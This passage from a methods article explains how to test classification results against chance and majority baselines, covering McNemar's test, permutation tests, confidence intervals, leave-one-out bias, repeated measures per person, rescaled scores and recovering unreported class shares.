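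In theory, changing only the prevalence affects neither the best cut for balanced accuracy nor the ROC area. In the simulation, the best cut ranged from 0.24 to 0.60, and the ROC area of the same model ranged from 0.879 to 0.999. The simulated events probably became easier to predict as they became rarer, so these results are weak evidence against either measure.

Whether a rising cut is a fault depends on how much harm each type of error does. Nikolopoulos accepts that it can be the right response if a missed event always does the same harm. But he argues that in banking supervision and similar fields, missing an event is worse the rarer such events are. Balanced accuracy applies one such weighting, counting a missed event as 99 times as bad as a false alarm at a prevalence of 1%, and 999 times as bad at 0.1%. Nikolopoulos proposes measures that let an institution set this trade-off itself.

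Researchers who detect anomalies, such as defects in factory photos, mostly avoid balanced measures. Hermary and colleagues explain that these measures don't reflect the class proportions a system will meet in use. But test sets often don't have those proportions either. In the MVTec photo collection, 73% of the test images are defective but only 3% of the pixels are, so the chance level of the area under the precision-recall curve is about 0.73 for images and 0.03 for pixels. In another common test, 90% of the cases are anomalies, so random scores give an area of about 0.90.

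Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows that recall, specificity and J, which don't otherwise depend on prevalence, all change with it when the reference labels contain mistakes. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, so its balanced accuracy is 0.85, and 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, independently of the classifier's errors. Its balanced accuracy then appears to be 0.78 if half of the cases are truly positive and 0.67 if a tenth are, because mislabelled negatives make up a large part of the apparent positive class when positives are rare.

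Foody also found that a classifier no better than a coin toss can have a fairly high MCC against faulty labels. This happens only when the classifier and the labels share errors, as two language models might if one produced the golden set and the other is the judge. Independent errors only move MCC closer to 0.

### Which measure fits which question

No measure in this group replaces all the others, because people use classifiers and test results for different purposes:

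| What a reader wants to know | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Whether the predictions are related to the truth, and how strongly, across datasets with the same classes but different shares | J or balanced accuracy |
| How well a model ranks cases before anyone chooses a prediction cut | ROC area |
| How much of the gap between an equal-rate guesser and perfect accuracy a classifier closes | Kappa |
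| How closely labels and predictions match in one population, or how well a judge detects small differences there | MCC at that population's prevalence |
| How often a positive prediction will be right in use | Precision at the prevalence expected in use |
| Which classifier does the least harm in use | Total harm of its errors at that prevalence, with a stated weight for each kind |

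## How should a result be tested against its baseline and reported?

A classifier with no skill can beat its chance level by luck, because its accuracy varies from one test set to another. Interpreting a lead over the baseline therefore requires knowing how large a lead luck could produce.

### How much luck can add

Guessing by coin toss, with a 50% chance of being right on each case, gets 125 of 250 cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 7.9 cases, or 3.2 percentage points. On about one test set in 18, it gets 138 or more right, an accuracy of at least 55.2%.

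Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if guessing would do at least as well no more than 5% of the time. That probability is the p-value. The table shows what a model needs to beat a coin toss by this standard:

| Test cases | Fewest correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 64.0% |
| 100 | 59 | 59.0% |
| 250 | 139 | 55.6% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 52.7% |
| 2,467 (the size of Essays) | 1,275 | 51.7% |

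The same calculation works for several equally common classes. *A high-precision synchronization and centroid-based framework for single-trial decoding* studies how well brain signals reveal what speech people are hearing. Guessing among its three classes would be right 33.3% of the time, but a participant with 300 trials needed 38.3% accuracy for significance, and one with 150 trials needed 40.7%.

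These thresholds are too low when the classes are unequal. If 70% of 250 cases are in one class, a classifier with no skill can pass the 55.6% threshold by always naming that class.

A better test of skill compares the model with a guesser that gives the same number of positive answers. van de Bijl and colleagues show that such a guesser's true positives follow a hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, like picking balls from an urn. With n cases, a actual positives and c positive predictions:

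Mean = c × a/n

Variance = c × (a/n) × (1 − a/n) × (n − c)/(n − 1)

The classifier from the first section labelled 36 of 100 cases positive and found 18 of the 30 positives. Picking 36 cases at random would find 10.8 positives on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2, and would find 18 or more about once in 800 tries. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the result, even though the classifier's accuracy of 70% only matches the majority baseline.

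### Testing a lead over the majority baseline

A separate question is whether a model's lead over the majority baseline could be luck. Suppose a model classifies openness correctly for 74% of the 250 MyPersonality users, of whom 176 are high and 74 low. It gets 185 users right, nine more than the 176 (70.4%) that always answering "high" would get. The majority rule's score on this test set is the same every time, whereas a coin toss's score would vary.

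McNemar's test answers it by looking only at the cases where one of the two methods is right and the other wrong. Here those are the users the model calls "low", because on all the others it gives the same answer as the majority rule. Each correct "low" is a gain for the model and each incorrect one a loss. If the model had no real advantage, gains and losses would be equally likely, so the test compares their difference with the scatter of a coin toss:

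z = (gains − losses) / √(gains + losses)

Suppose the model calls 35 users "low" and is right about 22 of them. Then z = 9/√35 = 1.52. A difference at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 13% of the time, so the lead is not significant.

The same lead can be stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how often the two methods disagree:

| "Low" answers | Gains | Losses | Accuracy | p-value |
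|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 3 | 74% | 0.02 |
| 35 | 22 | 13 | 74% | 0.13 |
| 65 | 37 | 28 | 74% | 0.27 |

A test against a fixed 70.4% that did not use the individual cases would give a p-value of 0.21 in all three rows. It would miss the good evidence in the first row and slightly overstate the weak evidence in the last. With the rates in the middle row, a researcher would need about 850 users for an 80% chance of a significant result.

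The predictions of the model with 35 "low" answers are clearly related to openness. Someone who labeled 35 users "low" at random would be correct for about 10.4 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and would reach the model's 22 correct "low" answers less than once in 10,000 test sets. But the data don't establish that the model is more accurate than always answering "high".

McNemar's test also compares two models on the same cases. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 cases, in which a new method corrects eight of the old method's errors and introduces one error of its own. The test does not use the other 11 cases, on which the two methods agree. The new method's accuracy is 35 percentage points higher, and the exact version of the test gives a p-value of 0.039.

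In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. At a nominal 5% level, the exact version's false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it is too cautious and misses real differences more often than it needs to. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed result from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5%. The p-values in the table above are mid-p values.

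### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test uses simulation to estimate how much a classifier's score varies by chance. The researcher shuffles the true labels among the cases, scores the predictions against the shuffled labels, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the predictions score at least as well as they do against the real labels. According to *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017), a small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis that the labels are independent of the data used to predict them.

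*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes two versions of the permutation test. One keeps the trained classifier fixed and tests whether its accuracy differs from chance. The other trains a new classifier for each shuffle of the labels and tests whether the method can learn anything from these data. The second version takes much more computing but tests the whole procedure, including any flaws in it.

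With two classes and fixed predictions, the first version needs no simulation. Shuffling changes neither the number of positives nor the number of positive predictions, so the number of true positives follows a hypergeometric distribution. When those two numbers are fixed, accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy, kappa and MCC all rise with the number of true positives, so they give the same p-value.

That p-value compares the model with random guessing that gives each answer as often as the model does, not with the majority baseline. For the classifier on the 100 cases, the shuffles average 55.6% accuracy, well below the 70% from always answering "negative". A model reported as "significantly above chance (permutation test)" may therefore be less accurate than the majority baseline.

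Some software builds its baseline by shuffling the labels. *Feature-Based Time-Series Analysis in R using the theft Package* (2022) describes one option that retrains the model on shuffled labels and another that uses no model and compares the shuffled labels with the originals. The second amounts to guessing each class in proportion to its size. With 250 cases split 70/30, the shuffled labels average 58% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Always naming the larger class scores 70%, more than four standard deviations higher, so it would look highly significant. The package also offers balanced accuracy, which avoids this error because always naming the larger class and shuffling the labels both score 0.5 on average.

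### Intervals

A p-value shows whether luck could explain a result, but not how large the model's real advantage might be. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, calculated by a method that captures the true value for about 95% of samples. For an accuracy of 74% on 250 cases, the interval runs from about 68% to 79%.

This interval includes the majority baseline of 70.4%, but researchers cannot tell from that whether the lead is real, because the interval is the same for all three models in the McNemar table, including the one with a significant lead. They need an interval for the difference in accuracy between the two methods on the same cases.

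Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested several ways of calculating 95% confidence intervals. The textbook formula takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. When the true value was high and the sample had fewer than 50 cases, the textbook intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, sometimes only about 60%. The Wilson interval, which in effect adds two successes and two failures to the data, did much better. For a recall of 0.88 on 30 positives, the textbook interval is 0.76 to nearly 1.00 and the Wilson interval is 0.72 to 0.96.

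The sample size for recall is the number of actual positives, and for precision it is the number of positive predictions. By Anglin's figures, estimating a recall of 0.90 to within 5 percentage points takes about 145 positives. If only a tenth of the texts are positive, the researcher has to label about 1,450 texts to find that many.

Balanced accuracy averages two proportions from separate groups of cases, so its standard error combines theirs:

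Standard error = ½ × √[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/positives + specificity × (1 − specificity)/negatives]

The model that answers "low" 35 times correctly classifies 163 of the 176 high users and 22 of the 74 low users. Its balanced accuracy is 0.61, with a standard error of 0.028 and an interval of about 0.56 to 0.67, which is entirely above the chance level of 0.5. Almost nine tenths of the variance comes from the 74 low users, so testing more high users would hardly narrow the interval.

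This formula is unreliable when either class is small or either rate is close to 0 or 1. The bootstrap is an alternative that works for any measure. It draws many test sets of the same size from the original cases, with replacement, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of their scores. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) studied intervals for 19 models on each of 24 tasks. They found that reliable intervals can require from a few dozen to several thousand cases, and that measures giving each class equal weight, such as balanced accuracy, need more cases than measures that weight all cases equally.

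Ordinary bootstrap intervals for F1 are also unreliable when positives are rare. In most of Anglin's simulations with 10% positives and 30 to 100 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true F1 less than 90% of the time. Adding one imaginary case to each cell of the confusion matrix before resampling almost always brought that rate close to 95%.

### When chance is below 50%

Some testing procedures, such as leave-one-out testing, push a no-skill model's score below its usual chance level. Leave-one-out testing trains a model on all cases but one, tests it on the omitted case, and repeats this for every case. Researchers often use it when data are scarce.

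*Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* describes an extreme failure of leave-one-out cross-validation with 50 positive and 50 negative cases. The classifier predicts the most common class in its training data. Holding out a positive case leaves 49 positives and 50 negatives, so the classifier predicts "negative", and holding out a negative case makes it predict "positive". It therefore scores 0% instead of 50%. With 51 positives and 49 negatives, positives remain the larger class whichever case is held out, and the same classifier scores 51%.

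Models that learn from the data have a milder form of the problem at any class balance. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, explain that removing a positive case slightly lowers the share of positives in the training data, and removing a negative case raises it. When there is little to learn from the data, many models predict something close to that share, so they give held-out positives slightly lower scores than held-out negatives.

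On random data, where the ROC area should be 0.5, logistic regression (a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome) averaged 0.23 in leave-one-out tests. Two other methods averaged 0.48. A model built to exploit the effect by predicting the opposite of the training average scored a perfect 1.0 on the same kind of data.

Giving every training set the same class balance fixes this. To do so, Austin and colleagues also remove one random training case from the class opposite to the held-out case. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median ROC area of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. Holding out larger groups with the same class balance as the whole dataset also works, if each class divides evenly among the groups. A permutation test that repeats the entire procedure for each shuffle would also reveal the problem, because the shuffled scores would centre below 0.5.

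### Cases that are not independent

The tests and intervals so far assume that cases are independent, but many datasets contain several texts or recordings per person. All of a person's texts have the same personality label, and a model often makes similar predictions for them, so it tends to be right or wrong about many of them at once.

With B texts per person, the variance of the estimated accuracy is about 1 + ρ(B − 1) times what it would be with the same number of independent texts, where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in correctness that lies between people. If 50 people each wrote 30 texts and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 3.9, so the 1,500 texts give about as much information as 385 independent ones. A no-skill model would then be about as likely to reach 54% on equal classes as it would be to reach 52% with 1,500 independent texts.

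*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) provides intervals and tests for grouped cases that cover accuracy, F1, sensitivity, specificity and MCC, including comparisons of two models on the same data. A simpler method is a bootstrap that resamples whole people instead of single texts. In Anglin's simulations with about three texts per person, this method gave intervals that were too narrow unless the data also included an imaginary person with one right and one wrong prediction. With about 30 texts per person, the bootstrap also had to resample the texts within each person.

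A worse problem arises when the same person's texts appear in both the training and the test data. The model can then learn to recognise the person and recall the label. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) proposes a permutation test for models that diagnose disease from repeated recordings. The test shuffles the labels between people but keeps each person's recordings together under one label. The shuffled labels are unrelated to disease, so models trained on them that still do better than guessing must be recognising people. To show that it has learned about the disease, a model has to beat those scores, not just 50%. Putting all of each person's data in either the training or the test set removes the problem.

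Repeating a test on the same data doesn't add cases. If researchers split 300 trials into training and test sets in 100 different ways, they make many more predictions but still have 300 trials.

### Choices made after seeing the results

Chance also inflates the reported accuracy when researchers try many options and report only the best. If ten models guess independently at random on 250 balanced cases, the highest accuracy among them will be about 55% on average. Researchers can get a similar boost by trying several prompts, or by cutting the scores at the mean, the median and the midpoint, and keeping whichever works best.

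Franz and von Luxburg (2014), in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*, measured how much choosing and scoring a prediction cut on the same trials inflates accuracy. They used people's reaction times to classify trials into two types. When they chose each person's cut on half of the trials and tested it on the other half, accuracy averaged 49.3%. When they chose and scored the best cut on all of the trials, accuracy rose to 53.7%, and the extra 4.4 points came from fitting the cut to noise.

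Researchers should fix the label cut in advance and choose the prediction cut, model and prompt using data that they don't use for the final test. If they report several cuts, they should show all the results.

### Significant differences that barely help classification

Franz and von Luxburg criticised a much-publicised claim that people detect liars better unconsciously than consciously. In the study behind it, participants watched videos of suspects, one lying and one telling the truth. When asked directly who was lying, they were right 49.6% of the time. They then sorted words such as "honest" or "deceitful" after a suspect's face had appeared too briefly to notice. They were faster when the face matched the word, such as a liar's face before "deceitful", and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The study concluded that people had unconsciously assessed the suspects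 accurately.

If that were right, it should be possible to tell from the reaction times whether the face matched the word. Franz and von Luxburg classified each trial as matching or not by splitting each participant's times at the median. This was 50.6% accurate, about as poor as the direct answers.

Reaction times differed by an average of 4.4 milliseconds between the two kinds of trial, while a single person's reaction times had a standard deviation of 146.5 milliseconds. Averaging over many trials and 66 participants reduced the uncertainty in the mean difference to 2 milliseconds, so the difference was statistically significant. Averaging doesn't help to classify a single trial, because individual reaction times still have a standard deviation of 146.5 milliseconds.

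For two equally common, normally distributed groups with the same spread, the best possible accuracy depends only on d, the difference between their means divided by the standard deviation:

| Difference in means (d) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.03 (the reaction times) | 50.6% |
| 0.2 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 66% |
| 2.0 | 84% |

A study with about 400 people per group has an 80% chance of finding a difference of d = 0.2 significant, but nobody could sort individuals very accurately using a difference that small. Franz and von Luxburg found influential brain research that relied on inferring accuracy from significance. They dispute that a significant difference shows unconscious processing to be accurate, not that such processing exists.

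When the test set is large, even a small improvement over chance can be statistically significant. On the 2,467 texts in the Essays dataset, 51.7% accuracy is significantly better than a coin toss, but at an even split it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05.

### What to report

A reader can judge a classification result if the paper gives the following:

- The number of cases in each class, for both the training and the test data. The test counts determine the chance levels, and the training counts show which class the model had more reason to favour. Di Cursi and colleagues also recommend publishing the distribution of traits. They point out that four of the eight earlier studies they describe did not. If people contributed several cases each, the number of people matters as well.
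- The label cut, the sample it came from, and the class that received the ties. "Median split" alone fits both 50/50 and 70/30 classes.
- The confusion matrix. Its four numbers let a reader calculate every measure that depends only on labels, including ones the researchers did not think of.
- The class treated as positive and the method of averaging, wherever F1, precision or recall appears. Swapping the classes can raise F1 without any change in the predictions.
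- The best no-skill score on the same measure. Accuracy needs the share of the larger class, F1 needs the score for answering "positive" every time, and macro-F1 for two classes needs 0.5.
- A confidence interval, and a case-by-case test if the paper claims to beat the majority baseline or another model. Without these, a reader can't tell a small real gain from luck.
- The correlation or average error on the original scores, if the classes came from a numerical score. These don't depend on the cut, so they are easier to compare between studies.
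- Precision at the prevalence expected in use. A test set with equal classes makes positive predictions look far more trustworthy than they will be where positives are rare.

Take the sentence "Our model predicts openness with 70% accuracy." With invented numbers, an adequate version could read:

> We counted people as high in openness if they scored above 3.75, the median of our 1,000 training participants, and counted those at exactly 3.75 as low. The training set had 485 high and 515 low participants, and the test set had 138 high and 112 low. Nobody was in both sets. The model correctly classified 103 of the 138 high participants and 72 of the 112 low ones in the test set. Its accuracy was 70.0% (95% interval 64–75%), compared with 55.2% for always predicting "high" (McNemar's test, p < 0.001). Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.58. If 30% of the people in a new group were high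 and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 47% of its "high" predictions would be correct.

The longer version gives the confusion matrix in one sentence, since the class sizes and the number of correct answers in each class determine the two error counts. It also shows that this 70% is nearly 15 points above the majority baseline. On the 250 MyPersonality users, 70% would mean 175 correct answers, one fewer than always answering "high" would get.

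### Rescaled scores

Some papers combine a score and its baseline into one number:

Rescaled score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

The result is 0 at the chance level and 1 for perfect predictions. Cohen's kappa applies this formula to accuracy. Sharma and colleagues applied it to weighted F1, with proportional guessing as the chance level.

Rescaling can reverse a comparison. In one test of whether a message to a therapist contained any biased pattern of thought, a model trained and tested on human labels had a weighted F1 of 0.813, compared with 0.809 for a model trained and tested on GPT-4o labels. After rescaling, the scores were 0.475 and 0.551, respectively. The human labels were more unequal and therefore easier to guess, with a chance level of about 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the GPT-4o labels. Rescaling against the best no-skill guesser for weighted F1 instead lowers both scores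 by a few points, but the model with GPT-4o labels still scores higher.

The value always depends on the guesser, though. For the model with 35 "low" answers and 74% accuracy, it can be anything from 0.12 to 0.48:

| Guesser | Chance accuracy | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Always "high" | 70.4% | 0.12 |
| Same rate as the model (Cohen's kappa) | 64.7% | 0.26 |
| Proportional | 58.3% | 0.38 |
| Coin toss | 50.0% | 0.48 |

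A rescaled score is therefore as hard to interpret as an accuracy without class shares if the guessing method behind its chance level isn't named. Sharma and colleagues call their measure a kappa, but unlike Cohen's kappa, it uses F1, and its chance level ignores how often the model chose each class.

Rescaling accuracy against the majority baseline also doesn't make results from different label cuts comparable. When its prediction cut is chosen to maximize accuracy, the predictor with a correlation of 0.5 has a rescaled score of 0.33 at an even split, 0.11 at 70/30 and 0.01 at 90/10. The scores are much closer, at 0.33, 0.32 and 0.25, when the baseline is a random guesser that predicts each class as often as the model does and the predictions and labels are cut at the same percentile.

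Rescaling accuracy against chance magnifies lucky gains as much as real ones. If the chance level is 0.9, the formula divides the difference between accuracy and chance by 0.1, so a lucky gain of two percentage points becomes a rescaled score of 0.2. The interval around the score needs the same rescaling.

### Recovering missing class shares

A reader can sometimes work out the class shares that a paper left out. Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by the class shares, so solving for the prevalence gives:

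π = (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity)

For the 100 cases, this is (0.700 − 0.743) / (0.600 − 0.743) = 0.30. The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity are equal, because accuracy is then the same at every prevalence.

When sensitivity and specificity differ but one of them is close to the accuracy, rounding can make the calculated prevalence inaccurate. Collot and colleagues compared two language-model judges, one of which had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity and accuracy that both round to 0.85. With these rounded figures, the formula gives a prevalence of 0, although 8.3% of the answers broke the rule. Unrounded values consistent with these figures could give a prevalence anywhere from 0 to about 11%.

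Many papers report precision and recall instead of specificity. If both refer to the positive class, the prevalence follows from the share of errors:

π = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall/precision)

For the same judge, with a precision of 0.32, this gives 0.15/1.855, or 8.1%, which is close to the true value despite the rounding. The formula works for any classifier that makes at least one error and finds at least one positive.

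Neither formula works with averages over the classes. Recall averaged over the classes, weighted by class share, always equals accuracy, so it adds no information. If a paper lists the same value for accuracy and recall, the recall is probably this weighted average.

The first formula can also expose mistakes. Accuracy must lie between sensitivity and specificity, and it equals one of them only if the two are equal or every case belongs to the same class. In a footnote, Di Cursi and colleagues imagine a model that correctly classifies 400 of 500 "high" cases and 200 of 500 "low" ones, and they give its accuracy as 80%. With success rates of 80% and 40%, an accuracy of 80% would require every case to be "high". The correct figure is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. The footnote also gives the F1 for "low" as about 0.3, but it is 0.5. Their broader point still holds, because an accuracy of 60% alone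 would not show that the model misses most of the "low" cases.
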